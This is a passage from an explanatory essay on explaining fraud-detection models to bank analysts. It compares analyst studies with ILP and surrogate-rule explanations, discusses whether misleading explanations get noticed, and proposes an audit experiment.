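In interviews after the second study, the analysts often asked for explanations that they could easily check against other parts of the payment data or compare with how they and their team usually made decisions. They also thought it would help to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments.

One analyst ignored explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. Another read and double-checked each explanation, but expected to speed up if the explanations proved trustworthy. Amarasinghe and colleagues think that this checking may account for some of the extra time and that analysts might do less of it with live payments.

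An ILP rule could meet the first request better than a list of six inputs. If the rule flags an account because it is new and received money from r, whom the bank has reported, the analyst can look up the opening date, the payment and the report. But she would be checking only that the facts are true. In the two-payment file from the first section, the surrogate rule's facts were true, but the network had flagged the payment for another reason. The bank could offer a record of past accuracy for surrogate rules too, but it would have to say whether "accurate" meant that the rules had matched the network's decisions or identified what drove them.

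### Understanding a rule, deciding with it and finding it wrong

The ILP trials mostly measured understanding, meaning whether people could apply a rule or strategy to new cases, while the fraud studies measured whether people made better decisions. Better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's ability to predict a model's output using explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped them with a real task. An analyst could understand an ILP rule perfectly and still make the same decision she would have made without it, especially if she had already noticed the facts it is based on.

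Neither group of experiments directly tested whether people can tell when an explanation is wrong. The second fraud study came closest, by showing analysts fake explanations that listed random or irrelevant inputs. The analysts rated the information much lower when they saw these, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong, but the fake explanations were often absurd. The misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students were plausible, and most of the students who saw a version without race and gender trusted the model.

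An audit requires people who can understand the rules and find errors in them. The rules don't have to improve analysts' decisions, because an analyst may learn nothing new from a rule that gives the true reason for an alert. With surrogate rules, the auditor also needs to test the network.

An experiment could combine the two lines of research by giving fraud analysts real alerts at the real fraud rate. One group would see only the score, a second would see the rules that made the decision, and a third would see surrogate rules, a few of which the researchers had made false but plausible. The researchers would record the analysts' decisions, the time they took, and how many false rules they caught. They could then give validators the same rules and access to the network, and measure how many more false rules the validators caught than the analysts did.
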